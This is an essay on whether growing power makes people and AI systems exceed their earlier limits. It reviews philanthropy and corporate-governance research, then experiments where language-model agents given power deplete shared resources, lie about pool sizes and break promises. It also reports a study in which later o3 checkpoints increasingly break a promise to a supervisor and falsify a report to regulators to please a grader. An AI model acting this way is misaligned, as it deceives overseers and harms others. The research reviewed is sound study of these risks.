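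About 80 percent of what the original signers have given went to private foundations. Donors to a foundation can no longer spend the money on themselves, but they often keep a say in where it goes. This would be an easy way to give for someone who had wanted wealth for the power it brings, but also for someone who just wanted the money spent carefully. A spokesperson for the Pledge called the 2025 findings "misleading" because they left out gifts to foundations. That claim doesn't seem right for the estimates of who had kept the promise, since the Arnolds were counted as having kept it mainly because of gifts to their own foundation.

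*Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports that American foundations holding more than $1 billion paid out a median of 5.1 percent of their assets in 2024, barely above the 5 percent that the law requires. Foundations' investments earned about 7.2 percent a year over a recent five-year period. At those rates, a foundation with $1 billion would have about $1.5 billion after twenty years of giving. The foundations of the living signers from 2010 paid out a median of 9.2 percent in 2023. At that rate, with the same investment returns, $1 billion would shrink to about $670 million over twenty years. So these donors don't appear to be using foundations mainly to store money, even if they like to keep control of it.

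The Giving Pledge is a weak test of whether people stop at enough, because it asks for half of a fortune and sets no fixed limit on what signers keep. Someone with $100 billion can keep $50 billion and still fulfil it. People also sign it in public, when they are already billionaires. Only about one in seven American billionaires signed in 2010, and those who did are presumably more generous than the rest.

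Buffett did say what would be enough for him. In his pledge letter, *My Philanthropic Pledge* (2010), he wrote that spending more than 1 percent of his shares on himself and his family would make them no happier, and promised more than 99 percent to philanthropy. Lake reports that he has given away over $60 billion, which is 30 percent of his wealth. His limit applies to what he spends, not what he holds, so it would be unfair to say he has exceeded it. In July 2026, after giving the Gates Foundation $48 billion, he ended those gifts and redirected his giving to foundations his family runs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After donating $48 billion to the Gates Foundation*). He may want to keep more control, or may just trust his children.

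Chuck Feeney, who made his money in duty-free shops and helped inspire the Pledge, is the clearest example of someone who stopped. He gave away his whole $8 billion fortune while he was alive and lived modestly afterwards. He told Gates to encourage people to give as much as they could during their lifetimes, not just half. Of the 22 American signers who had died by 2025, he was the only one who had given everything away.

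## What do monopolists and protected managers do with their freedom?

Signers of the Giving Pledge can do what they like with their own money, but heads of large companies mostly spend other people's money, and rivals and shareholders limit their choices.

Suppose a firm sells a million lamps a year at $10 each, and each lamp costs $9.80 to make. Its profit is $200,000. If the chief executive spends $500,000 on a grander headquarters, the firm loses money, and if he raises the price to pay for it, customers buy elsewhere. A firm without competitors might charge $14, make $4.2 million, and still have $3.7 million after paying for the same headquarters. *Corporate Purpose and Corporate Competition* (2021), a law review article, similarly argues that a monopolist can pay for social aims and still prosper.

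Chief executives of large American companies rarely own much of the business, and the scattered shareholders who might object to the headquarters find it hard to supervise them. One of the stronger threats to managers is a hostile takeover, in which an outsider buys the shares against the managers' wishes and replaces them. A manager whose company earns large profits and who has no fear of takeovers has about as much freedom as anyone in business can have.

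### Two predictions

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, argued that such managers build empires. The danger is greatest when a firm has free cash flow, which is money left over after paying for every project worth doing. Managers could return this money to shareholders, but then they would control less of it. Even managers who don't value size for its own sake have reasons to spend it on expansion, because they gain power, usually get higher pay, and create senior posts into which they can promote their subordinates.

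Jensen's main example is the oil industry after 1973. Crude prices rose tenfold, which made the companies very profitable. By the late 1970s, people were using less oil and the industry had too many refineries, so it needed to shrink even though it was still making a lot of money. Instead, the companies kept exploring, although what they found was worth an estimated 60 to 90 cents for each dollar spent. They also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Jensen thought heavy borrowing would help, because a manager who has to pay interest can't spend that money on an acquisition.

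The economist John Hicks made a different prediction in 1935, suggesting that the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life. On this view, a manager with no one to fear avoids trouble. He keeps the old factory open to avoid a fight with the union, and he doesn't open a new one, because that is a lot of work.

In both predictions, managers neglect the shareholders, but the predictions differ on whether people with more freedom use it to get more power. Hicks's manager has more power than he needs and uses it to be left alone.

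### Managers whom the law protected

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, tested the predictions with laws that many American states passed in the 1980s and early 1990s. Under these laws, someone who bought a large block of a company's shares without the board's approval had to wait three to five years before merging with the company or selling its assets. Buyers often relied on such sales to repay their loans, so the laws should have made hostile takeovers harder.

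Each state's law applied to companies legally registered there, wherever their factories were. Bertrand and Mullainathan could therefore compare two factories in New York, one owned by a company registered in Delaware and the other by a company registered in California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the first company's managers gained protection, but both factories faced the same local economy. The data covered manufacturing plants from 1976 to 1995.

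| What they measured | Typical level | Change after the law |
|---|---|---|
| Production workers' hourly wage | $7.60 | Up about 1% |
| Wages in head offices and similar sites | Not given | Up about 4% |
| Yearly chance that a firm shuts or sells a plant | 9% | Down about 2 points |
| Yearly chance that a plant is new to its firm | 6.5% | Down about 2 points |
| Return on capital | 21% | Down 0.8 points |
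| Size of the firm | About 12 plants | No clear change |

Productivity also fell slightly compared with other plants in the same industry. These managers opened and bought fewer plants, the opposite of what empire builders would do. Bertrand and Mullainathan concluded that the average manager prefers a quiet life and may raise wages to avoid conflict with workers. The one sign of empire building was in the head offices, where employment rose by roughly 8 to 11 percent, apparently because the managers liked having more well-paid staff around them.

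Protection could lead firms to open and close fewer plants by making management worse in general, even if nobody had decided to take things easy. *Management and Firm Dynamism* presents a model in which good management makes it cheaper to buy, sell, open and close plants.

### Did the laws protect anyone?

The more serious objection is that the managers may already have been safe from takeovers. A company can adopt a poison pill, a plan that lets every shareholder except the hostile buyer acquire extra shares, which makes the takeover ruinously expensive. Delaware's courts approved the pill in 1985, three years before the state passed its takeover law. *The Law and Finance of Anti-Takeover Statutes* (Kahan, 2014) argues that the later law therefore added little protection, and that Delaware companies typically make up about half the data in such studies. Kahan and the legal scholar Emiliano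 Catan also re-examined three other studies of takeover laws, and the results disappeared after they corrected errors in the data and methods.

Bertrand and Mullainathan had found much the same pattern when they left Delaware out, but excluding it helps less than it seems to, because other states soon accepted the poison pill too. Baker (2025) explains in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much* that a board can usually adopt a pill within a day, so even a company without one has most of its protection.

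Karpoff and Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, found that accounting for other laws, court decisions and companies' own defences substantially changed the conclusions of nine earlier studies. Their earlier draft, *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments* (2013), points out that 38 states had strict takeover laws until the Supreme Court effectively struck them down in 1982. Many of the early years treated as unprotected in the data therefore had strong protection. Some companies had also lobbied for the later laws. For five of the draft's seven outcomes, the effect came mainly from these companies, which may already have been in trouble.

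The problem with the early years probably doesn't explain the quiet life result, since Bertrand and Mullainathan found similar effects using only data from 1987 to 1995. Karpoff and Wittry also tested company-level figures such as debt and return on assets, but didn't test wages or plant openings. They still think some takeover laws had real effects.

Baker is more sceptical, partly because of how researchers usually study laws that states pass in different years. Suppose each law raises wages by an extra 1 percent a year once it passes, and one state passes its law in 1985 and another in 1988. Between 1988 and 1990, wages rise by an extra 2 percent in both states, so comparing them over that period shows no effect, even though both laws raised wages. The standard method mixes comparisons like this with better ones, which can hide a real effect, distort its size or reverse its direction.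 Baker reanalysed Karpoff and Wittry's outcomes with newer methods that avoid this problem and found little sign that the laws had changed anything.

So many researchers have used the same laws that some of their findings must be flukes. In *Reusing Natural Experiments*, Heath, Ringgenberg and colleagues (2022) counted 114 tested outcomes, of which 73 were statistically significant. After a correction for the number of tests, 28 remained significant. If the laws had changed nothing, about 6 of the 114 would have been significant by luck, so luck alone is unlikely to explain 73. But the correction doesn't address whether the laws gave managers any new protection. The quiet life is still a believable account of what secure managers do, though the best-known evidence for it is now in doubt.

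### Safer jobs, weaker shareholders and sudden money

Bu, Li and Xiao (2025), in *Managerial job security and firm diversification*, studied a different kind of protection. From the 1970s, courts in many states stopped employers from dismissing employees, including managers, without good cause if the employer had implied that the job would last. Safer jobs should have led managers to expand into more industries if they do so because they enjoy running a larger company, but to cut back if they do so to keep one bad year in one industry from costing them their jobs.

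Diversification fell by about 9 percent, mostly because firms sold off businesses. For a firm split evenly between two industries, that is like going from $5 billion in each to $6.5 billion in one and $3.5 billion in the other. The sales also tended to raise the firms' value.

This is a rare case where researchers can observe what people do once their power is safer. These managers gave up territory once they needed it less, as Hobbes would predict of people who seek power for safety. But Bu and colleagues also rely on laws that states adopted at different times, so their result needs some of the same caution.

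A more recent law had worse results. A 2017 Nevada bill made it clear that directors there needn't put shareholders first and protected them from shareholders' lawsuits, as *The Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy* (2025) explains. Bennett, Stulz and Wang (2025), in *What are the Costs of Weakening Shareholder Primacy?*, found that the affected firms lost more than 4 percent of their value, made worse acquisitions and invested less efficiently. Their environmental and social performance also got worse, so the managers don't seem to have used their freedom to help anyone else. The worse acquisitions could come from empire building or carelessness.

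Unexpected cash gives managers another kind of freedom. *Cash windfalls and acquisitions* (von Beschwitz, 2018) studies a German tax reform that let companies sell their stakes in other firms tax-free. Companies that could raise cash this way became 14 percent more likely to buy another company, and investors reacted worse to their purchases than before. *What Do Firms Do with Cash Windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) looks at eleven firms that had won or settled a lawsuit. An earlier version (Blanchard and Lopez-de-Silanes, 1993) concludes that managers try to keep the firm alive and independent, with themselves in charge.

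Swedish lottery winners mostly took a little time off, whereas these companies spent at least some of their money on growth. Managers can't keep a windfall the way a lottery winner can. They get little of it if they hand it to the shareholders, but if they use it to buy another company, they get to run that company.

### Google's warning about advertising

Unlike these managers, the founders of Google left a record, of sorts, of what they had once thought proper. In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described their new search engine in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

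For example, they noted that their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, which a search engine would have trouble defending to phone companies that bought its ads. They also worried about bias too subtle for users to notice, such as a small boost for friendly companies and a small penalty for competitors. They thought it was crucial to have a transparent search engine in the academic world.

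Google started selling search advertisements in 2000. In 2024 its advertising revenue was over $260 billion, about three-quarters of its parent company's total. The founders had warned against advertising, but the case is a rather poor fit for the test for having gone too far. Their warning was a prediction about incentives, not a promise to avoid advertising. They also changed course before they had much power, when Google was a small company losing money and needed income.

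Google's founders had a new standard by 2004, when the company first sold shares to the public. They told investors in a letter that its search results were unbiased and that nobody could pay for a place in them. Separating advertisements from results is a reasonable answer to the problem the phone study raised, but it doesn't answer the founders' worry about hidden bias, because outsiders can't inspect how Google ranks pages.

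In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google "is a monopolist, and it has acted as one to maintain its monopoly." In 2021 Google had paid companies such as Apple more than $26 billion, largely to be the default search engine. According to the ruling, Google's research in 2020 indicated that it could make its search results significantly worse without losing search revenue. Google had the kind of freedom Hicks had in mind, but it doesn't appear to have chosen the quiet life. Mehta also called its search engine the best in the industry and credited its engineers with steady innovation.

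The ruling was about how Google kept competitors out, so it doesn't show that the 1998 prediction about advertisers came true. A European case comes closer to the other worry, that a search engine would boost friendly companies. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for placing its own shopping service above competing ones, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

In September 2025 Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts and ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and go on paying for default placement. Google replied that people use it because they want to, and that sharing data could harm their privacy. It appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal the next month.

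Page and Brin can't easily blame the shareholders for all this. They gave up daily management in 2019 but kept special shares with ten votes each, which together give them a majority. They could have accepted a smaller business, though that would have disappointed employees who are partly paid in shares, and a less scrupulous competitor might have taken over the market. Their votes make them more responsible for what Google does than most founders are for their companies, but we can't tell from Google's size how much they wanted it to grow.

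### Rockefeller after he stopped working

John D. Rockefeller founded Standard Oil in Ohio in 1870. Within a few weeks in 1872, he bought out most of the competing refiners in Cleveland, helped by secret discounts from the railways. By about 1880, his company refined roughly 90 percent of American oil. He believed he was rescuing the industry from ruinous competition, but many of the refiners he bought out thought he had given them no choice.

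Unlike Carnegie, Rockefeller never set himself a limit that he could later break. The clear turning point in his career came in the mid-1890s, when he was in his fifties and in poor health, and gradually stopped going to the office. He kept the title of president, but John Archbold ran the company, which continued to use many of the same methods. In 1911 the Supreme Court ordered the company to be split into 34. Rockefeller owned about a quarter of the shares, and their price then rose so much that his fortune reached around $900 million in 1913.

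Rockefeller became far richer in retirement, when he was playing golf, than he had been while building Standard Oil. The company's conduct and the growth of his fortune both continued without his daily attention, so neither is a reliable guide to what he wanted in those years, including how much he loved money.

Rockefeller's giving is better evidence, since he had to decide on it. He gave away about $540 million over his life. He had given part of his wages to churches and charities since his first job, at 16, and recorded the amounts in a ledger, so his generosity was not just an attempt to repair his reputation in old age. But he was just as devout and generous in the years when he was forcing competitors to sell. His values seem to have varied more between settings than over time, which is consistent with shard theory.

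### Separating the person from the firm

A company can grow even if its leaders don't especially want it to. Investors expect higher profits, competitors will take any customers it neglects, and a chief executive who is content with its current size may soon lose the job to someone who wants it to grow. A monopolist faces less of this pressure, but most monopolists had to win a competitive market first, and they may keep the staff and habits that helped them win.

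Individual leaders still affect how firms behave. *Managing with Style* (Bertrand and Schoar, 2001) followed top managers as they moved between firms and found that differences between managers explained a significant part of how firms invested, raised money and organised themselves. *Eclipse of Rent Sharing* (Acemoglu, He and le Maire, 2025) compared chief executives with and without business degrees. Within five years of a firm appointing one with a business degree, wages fell by 6 percent in the United States and 3 percent in Denmark. These firms didn't then produce, invest or hire more than others.

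All of these chief executives had power over wages, but those with business degrees used it differently. Their training may have changed them, or people already inclined to use power that way may have been more likely to study business. Either way, we can learn something about the managers from the difference in wages, because Acemoglu and colleagues compared them with others in the same position. We have no such comparison for Google or Standard Oil, so we don't know how large either would have become under someone who cared less about growth.

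## How do AI agents behave when they are given power over others?

Researchers can put several AI models in the same position of power and repeat the situation as often as they like, which is impossible with historical cases such as the founder of Standard Oil. The experiments use language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A researcher describes the rules and a role, such as king or manager, to the model and records what it chooses.

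### Kings and a shared pool

Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted an experiment that Cox, Ostrom and Walker had run with people in 2011. Four copies of a model share a pool of $120. In each of up to twelve rounds, each copy can take as much as $30, and whatever remains then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. The pool collapses if less than $12 remains. An agent's payoff for the round is

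(amount it takes) / 3 + (amount remaining) / 4.

Taking $12 earns an agent $4 but lowers its share of the remainder by $3, so it gains $1 while each of the other three loses $3.

Borah varied how much power one of the four had. A boss moves last, after seeing what the others took, but still can't take more than $30. A king moves last and can take everything that remains. In the last version, the king also tells the others how large the pool is before they choose, and can lie about it. Eleven models played each version five times. The table, calculated from Borah's survival rates, shows how many of each version's 55 games lasted all twelve rounds.

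| Version | Games that lasted twelve rounds |
|---|---|
| Four equals | 52 of 55 |
| One boss | 36 of 55 |
| One king | 15 of 55 |
| One king who announces the pool | 7 of 55 |

The $30 limit made a large difference. As boss, GPT-5 took more than its sustainable share in every round, but the pool always lasted. As king, it depleted the pool in about four rounds. The two roles differed only in what they allowed the model to do, so the result fits the suspicion that many people are moderate because their means are limited.

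However, emptying the pool isn't in the king's own interest either. Suppose the other three always take $12 each, leaving $84. A king who takes all of it in the first round earns $28 and nothing afterwards. A king who takes $24 leaves $60, which doubles back to $120, so it can earn $23 a round for eleven rounds and $28 in the last, or $281 in total. When Borah asked six of the models to choose between taking the maximum at once and a sustainable plan that paid more over several rounds, they chose the sustainable plan 92 to 96 percent of the time. Yet GPT-4o-mini, one of the six, exhausted the pool in the first round of every game it played as king. The instructions gave a formula for the payoff "this month" and no overall goal, so some models may just have maximised that month's payoff, which looks more like short-sightedness than a desire for power.

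GPT-4o was much more restrained as king. It took about $15 a round and kept the pool going in all five games, then took about $75 in the last round, explaining that there was "no need to consider sustainability." It seems to have held back only to earn more in later rounds, since it stopped when none were left.

The 19 human kings in the original experiment took $18.16 on average. Borah compares this with what the models took in their first round, where GPT-4o came closest, at $17.40, while GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. But the people played only one round, so they had no future pool to protect. The fairer comparison is with the models' last round, in which GPT-4o took about four times as much as the human kings.

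Across six models, the kings who could announce the size of the pool gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds, but the instructions told the king that the figure didn't have to be true and warned the other players that it might not be. The lies also weren't always clever, since GPT-4o-mini consistently overstated the pool, which gave the others a reason to take more.

### Managers, wages and elections

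*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports twelve experiments with six models in a game that resembles a workplace. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common fund, which grows by 60 percent and is then split equally. An agent gets back only 0.32 tokens for each token it contributes, so it earns more by keeping its tokens, but the group earns most if everyone gives everything. In some versions, a manager sees what each agent gave and can punish or reward the agent.

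With no manager and no messages, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o contributed something in almost every round, Grok 3 did so in 16 percent of rounds, and Qwen Plus never did. Under a manager, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so in 56 to 76 percent of rounds, but Qwen kept making false promises. Across all the experiments, it broke 13.3 percent of its promises, far more than any other model.

Small differences in this study mean very little. Seyedin and colleagues twice ran the condition without a manager or messages, and DeepSeek V3 contributed in 64 percent of rounds in one experiment and 97 percent in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 96 percent to 55.5 percent.

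The wage experiment comes closest to testing whether agents seek power. Candidates for manager could send private messages to voters, and the table shows how many deals each model offered per 100 turns, with and without a manager's salary of 5 tokens a round.

| Model | Deals offered, no salary | Deals offered, with salary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
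| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Deal-making fell when the job cost the manager 3 tokens a round instead. So most of these models campaigned harder for office when it paid, as we would expect if they wanted it for instrumental reasons. The researchers also told every agent to maximise its own earnings, so an agent that traded favours for a paid job was following instructions. Some of the messages they counted as deals only proposed that both agents contribute more, which is hardly corrupt.

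Another experiment varied how much the agents learned about the manager's punishments. When everyone could see the punishments, Claude, GPT-4o and Grok broke no promises. When agents lost tokens without learning who had punished them or why, the three models broke 2.0, 2.4 and 4.3 percent of their promises. Seyedin and colleagues compare this to people who cheat when nobody is watching. The comparison is imperfect because the manager could see every contribution in both conditions. The differences are also small for such a noisy study.

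The agents voted for a manager every five rounds. In groups from a single model family, the first elected manager kept the job through all 27 elections. In mixed groups, the manager lost 4 of 48 elections, with Claude and Grok taking the job from each other. Managers could keep winning without being especially popular because voters who opposed them split their votes among several challengers. With five voters, a manager can win with two votes if three challengers get one each.

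This is quite different from a president outstaying a term limit, because no manager had promised to leave and the rules allowed re-election. In a group of identical models, the challenger is also a copy of the manager, so the other agents have little reason to expect a new manager to do better.

### Generous dictators

Other models were generous when given complete power. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. People give away about 28 percent on average. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models play the game, collecting up to 100 answers from each model in each condition. Most of the models usually split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they tended to give away more than half. Qwen was the main exception and kept more for itself.

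The difference from Borah's kings may come from how the researchers posed the problem. A fair answer is obvious when dividing $10 with another participant, but less obvious in the pool game, which presents a payoff formula and a number to choose. A model also can't spend $10, so it gives up nothing by being generous.

The results depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company or researcher puts before a conversation. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but the long one used for DeepSeek's chatbot made several models, including Gemini, much more generous. Gemini also gave away far more when the researchers wrote the currency as "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin." It would be odd to call this a stable concern for fairness. The other two games each used mostly one set of instructions, so their results may be just as sensitive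 to wording.

### Power or imitation?

Language models learn from a lot of human writing, including much about kings and bosses. A model playing a tyrant may be continuing a familiar kind of story rather than pursuing power as a goal.

The best evidence that models pick up human habits of this kind comes from conversation. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, gave six models roles such as school principal and teacher, or head chef and sous chef. Human leaders tend to say "we" more and "I" less than the people under them, and four of the six models followed this pattern. For GPT-4.1, words like "we" made up 3.66 percent of the senior character's words and 2.94 percent of the junior character's. The models gained nothing by choosing these pronouns, so imitation is by far the most likely explanation.

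The roles affected the models' decisions as well as their style. All six models were easier to persuade when the other speaker had higher status, though the gap was often small. GPT-5 gave way in 18.2 percent of conversations with a superior and 15.7 percent of those with a subordinate. The models were also more likely to go along with harmful requests from a superior. GPT-4.1 complied with 9.8 percent of these and 6.1 percent of those from a subordinate. An agent that learned deference from human text could therefore do harm, whatever its motives.

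Borah tested whether the labels prompted imitation by replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names such as "Agent D." GPT-4o-mini still took nearly everything and GPT-4o still kept the pool going, so the word "king" didn't cause either model's behaviour. But the test doesn't rule out imitation altogether, because textbooks contain many examples of selfish people ruining a shared pool, and a model could recognise the situation without the labels.

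All of these games have a further weakness as tests of what power does. A model that becomes king gets a paragraph of text and some imaginary dollars, while a person who becomes president can do things that were impossible the year before and spends years being rewarded for doing them. The experience also doesn't retrain the model, so all that changes between the first round and the twelfth is that it has the earlier rounds to read. The researchers didn't ask the models beforehand how a king or manager ought to behave, so we can't compare their conduct with a standard they had already stated. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

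### What training rewards

Training does change a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. This is much closer to the case of the financier whose successful deals strengthen the habit of looking for another one.

The grader's approval is a proxy for what the developers want. A model that aims at good work behaves the same as one that aims at a high score, as long as the grader scores good work highly. Similarly, a person who wants wealth for its benefits behaves like a person who wants wealth for its own sake, until more wealth stops bringing those benefits.

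Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to pull them apart. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed, and then gave both copies the same tasks. For a habit such as using single quotation marks in computer code, they compared

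(rate when the grader likes it and the leadership doesn't) − (rate when the leadership likes it and the grader doesn't).

A positive difference means the model follows the grader's preference over users'. Reversing both preferences at once is important because a model that learned only that the grader likes single quotation marks might infer that users like them too, and use them to be helpful.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one training run that was meant to raise its abilities and included no safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, the leadership and European law, though this increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of these other parties.

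The most worrying result concerns honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to complete its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader would reward. The late version was more honest than the early one when it expected honesty to score well, so an ordinary honesty test could have made it look like the better model. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

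Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They also tried it on a model that an outside group had trained to cheat on its tests. That training raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

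We can learn more about proxies from this than from the games, because real rewards shaped the model and the test separates the proxy from what it stood for. But the model gained only ability during training, not power over anyone, and the standard it broke was set by its developers. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that seeks approval as an end from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. Carnegie's millions present the same difficulty. Safety training, which these versions lacked, might also change whose side a model takes.

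In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the finding with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, but the effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so both results could be right, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning always has this effect.

### When reward-seeking should spread

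A trait can spread in training even if nobody means to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks such traits with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates a trait's spread to how closely it goes along with success. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 percent of its attempts, and succeeds in 60 percent of those but only 50 percent of the rest. If training strengthens attempts in proportion to their success, the share that involve thinking about the grader becomes

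(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.23.

After ten such rounds it would be about 61 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a small advantage adds up.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. *Physics of RL*, an earlier essay, presents a toy model of when reward-seeking should emerge and proposes that more varied training makes it more likely.

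Suppose each round of training on one kind of task makes a trick suited to that task 1.3 times as strong, while each round on any task makes the tendency to think about the grader 1.2 times as strong. After 20 rounds on a single task, the trick is about 190 times as strong as at the start, and the tendency is about 38 times as strong. If the 20 rounds are instead spread evenly over ten tasks, each with its own trick, every trick gets only two rounds and becomes about 1.7 times as strong, while the tendency still becomes about 38 times as strong.

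Money has a similar advantage for people. If the hypothesis is right, a general assistant should seek its grader's approval more strongly than a specialist with the same amount of training. Researchers could check this by giving both models the test that Højmark and colleagues used on o3.

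## How far does the human record carry over to capable AI?

A model that learns to please its grader is a little like a financier who learns to love deals, but a likeness isn't an argument. To get from presidents and tycoons to AI, one has to accept something like these four premises:

1. People hold many learned values, each active in certain settings.
2. Some people go past their prior standards when their means grow.
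3. The growth in their means causes them to do so.
4. A capable AI would share that cause.

If all four are true, then when AI systems with many context-bound values gain much greater means, at least some of them will probably go past limits they used to keep.

Optimists also need premise 4, or something close to it. If they expect AI to stay decent because most powerful people still love their children, they are assuming that whatever keeps people decent would also work in an AI. If humans and AI are too different to compare, the human record is no reason for either optimism or fear about AI.

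### The premises about people

Premise 1, that people hold many learned values, is probably true in a loose sense. Rockefeller, for example, supported his church and forced out his competitors in the same years. These values may not all be learned, since Yudkowsky thinks people inherit some of their response to power. But the argument requires only that people have many values instead of a single goal. Where the values come from matters only when we ask whether an AI would have them too.

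Premise 2 is easy to accept because it is only about some people, and Carnegie and Museveni are enough to make it true. It leaves open how many people are like them, and we have no record of what most of the rich and powerful once thought proper.

Premise 3, that growing means are the cause, could mean that greater means change what people do or that they change what people want. The first reading is well supported, since leaders randomly given more power in an experiment broke a recorded standard more often than other leaders did. The second is much less certain, because a bigger prize can explain some of the change in the experiments, and selection and danger can explain much of what rulers do.

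For some purposes the difference doesn't matter. A person who worries about what an AI would do if it could take control of a country needs only the claim about conduct. The claim about values matters more to developers who hope to give an AI good values at the start and rely on them afterwards.

### Values that steer

Turner begins his case for optimism by defining a value as an influence on decisions (*Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading*). Someone who values candy has perhaps a few thousand small habits that push them towards candy in particular situations, such as reaching for it on sight or planning a trip to get some when hungry. They could lose many of these habits and still like candy. Similarly, one student may care slightly more about grades and another about learning, but both will probably study and do well.

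In the models behind Goodhart's law, an agent searches for whatever scores highest on some measure, so it finds any error in the measure. Turner argues that people use their values differently. A love of candy leads people to plan ways to get candy. They don't look for the plan that would most excite the candy-loving part of their brain, so they aren't searching for flaws in their love of candy.

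Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her child to work hard. Suppose she could make the child care either about working hard or about her judgment that they are working hard. A child who cares about her judgment has a reason to fool her, and will find more ways to do it as they get cleverer. The child who cares about working hard has no such reason, because fooling her wouldn't get any work done.

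The second child can still make mistakes. Anyone who picks the best-looking of many options tends to pick one they have overrated, which is known as the optimizer's curse. If all the options are equally good and a person's errors in judging them follow a bell curve, the person will on average overrate the best-looking of 3 options by 0.85 standard deviations, the best-looking of 1,000 by 3.24 and the best-looking of a million by 4.86.

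A capable AI might consider many options, but Turner thinks it would also choose which ones to think about. An AI that wanted diamonds could predict that certain lines of thought would trick it, and would avoid them because being tricked yields fewer diamonds. This seems right for errors an agent can foresee, but it helps less with unforeseen ones, which do more damage if very large errors are fairly common, as in the strong form of Goodhart's law.

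Turner doesn't claim that every set of values is safe. A superintelligent agent that cared mainly about something worthless, and not about people, would still be deadly. Turner also admits to having no satisfactory design for the kind of agent the argument describes. The argument therefore applies only to an AI that already cares about roughly the right things, and training may not produce one. The later versions of o3, which increasingly followed the grader's wishes, look more like the child who cares about being judged well.

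We can check another part of the argument against the human record. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he stays at a particular holiday home with his wife. If he knows this about himself, his kinder values will lead him to avoid the house and try to get rid of the flaw.

Carnegie set a date for leaving business because he feared what making money would do to him, but he stayed for decades. Shard theory suggests that a value can keep someone out of a situation that would change them only if it is active when they decide whether to enter. Carnegie's fear was active when he set the date, but perhaps not when he had the chance to buy a rival. The king of Bhutan did better by giving other people the power to remove him, which didn't depend on how he would feel later.

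Even so, Carnegie gave away most of his money, and Rockefeller kept giving, as he had since he was 16. Powerful people usually keep their friends, their tastes and at least some of their scruples. This is fairly good evidence that a flawed mix of values doesn't reduce to a single drive the first time a person's means grow a hundredfold. It is weaker evidence of how powerful people treat strangers, because loving one's family and growing vegetables rarely get in the way of power. Kategaya lost his post when his friendship with Museveni got in the way of Museveni's power.

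### Would human hearts also fail?

In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Carlsmith asks whether the usual argument for AI risk also applies to people. The argument is that two sets of values can agree in ordinary cases but differ in extreme ones. An agent with enough power can search a huge range of possible futures for the one that scores highest on its own values. By anyone else's values, that future may be no better than a random arrangement of matter, which most people would consider worthless.

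This argument applies to people as well as machines. Yudkowsky's examples of ruined futures include repeating one perfect experience forever and living inside a machine that supplies pleasant illusions, but some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with such futures. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want to prevent suffering. They agree about most things today, but if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians might fill it with bliss and negative utilitarians might prefer it empty.

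Carlsmith borrows a comparison from the writer Scott Alexander, who likens moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city and then split. People built these systems to fit the same familiar cases, so their agreement on those cases is weak evidence of what each system would recommend in unfamiliar ones.

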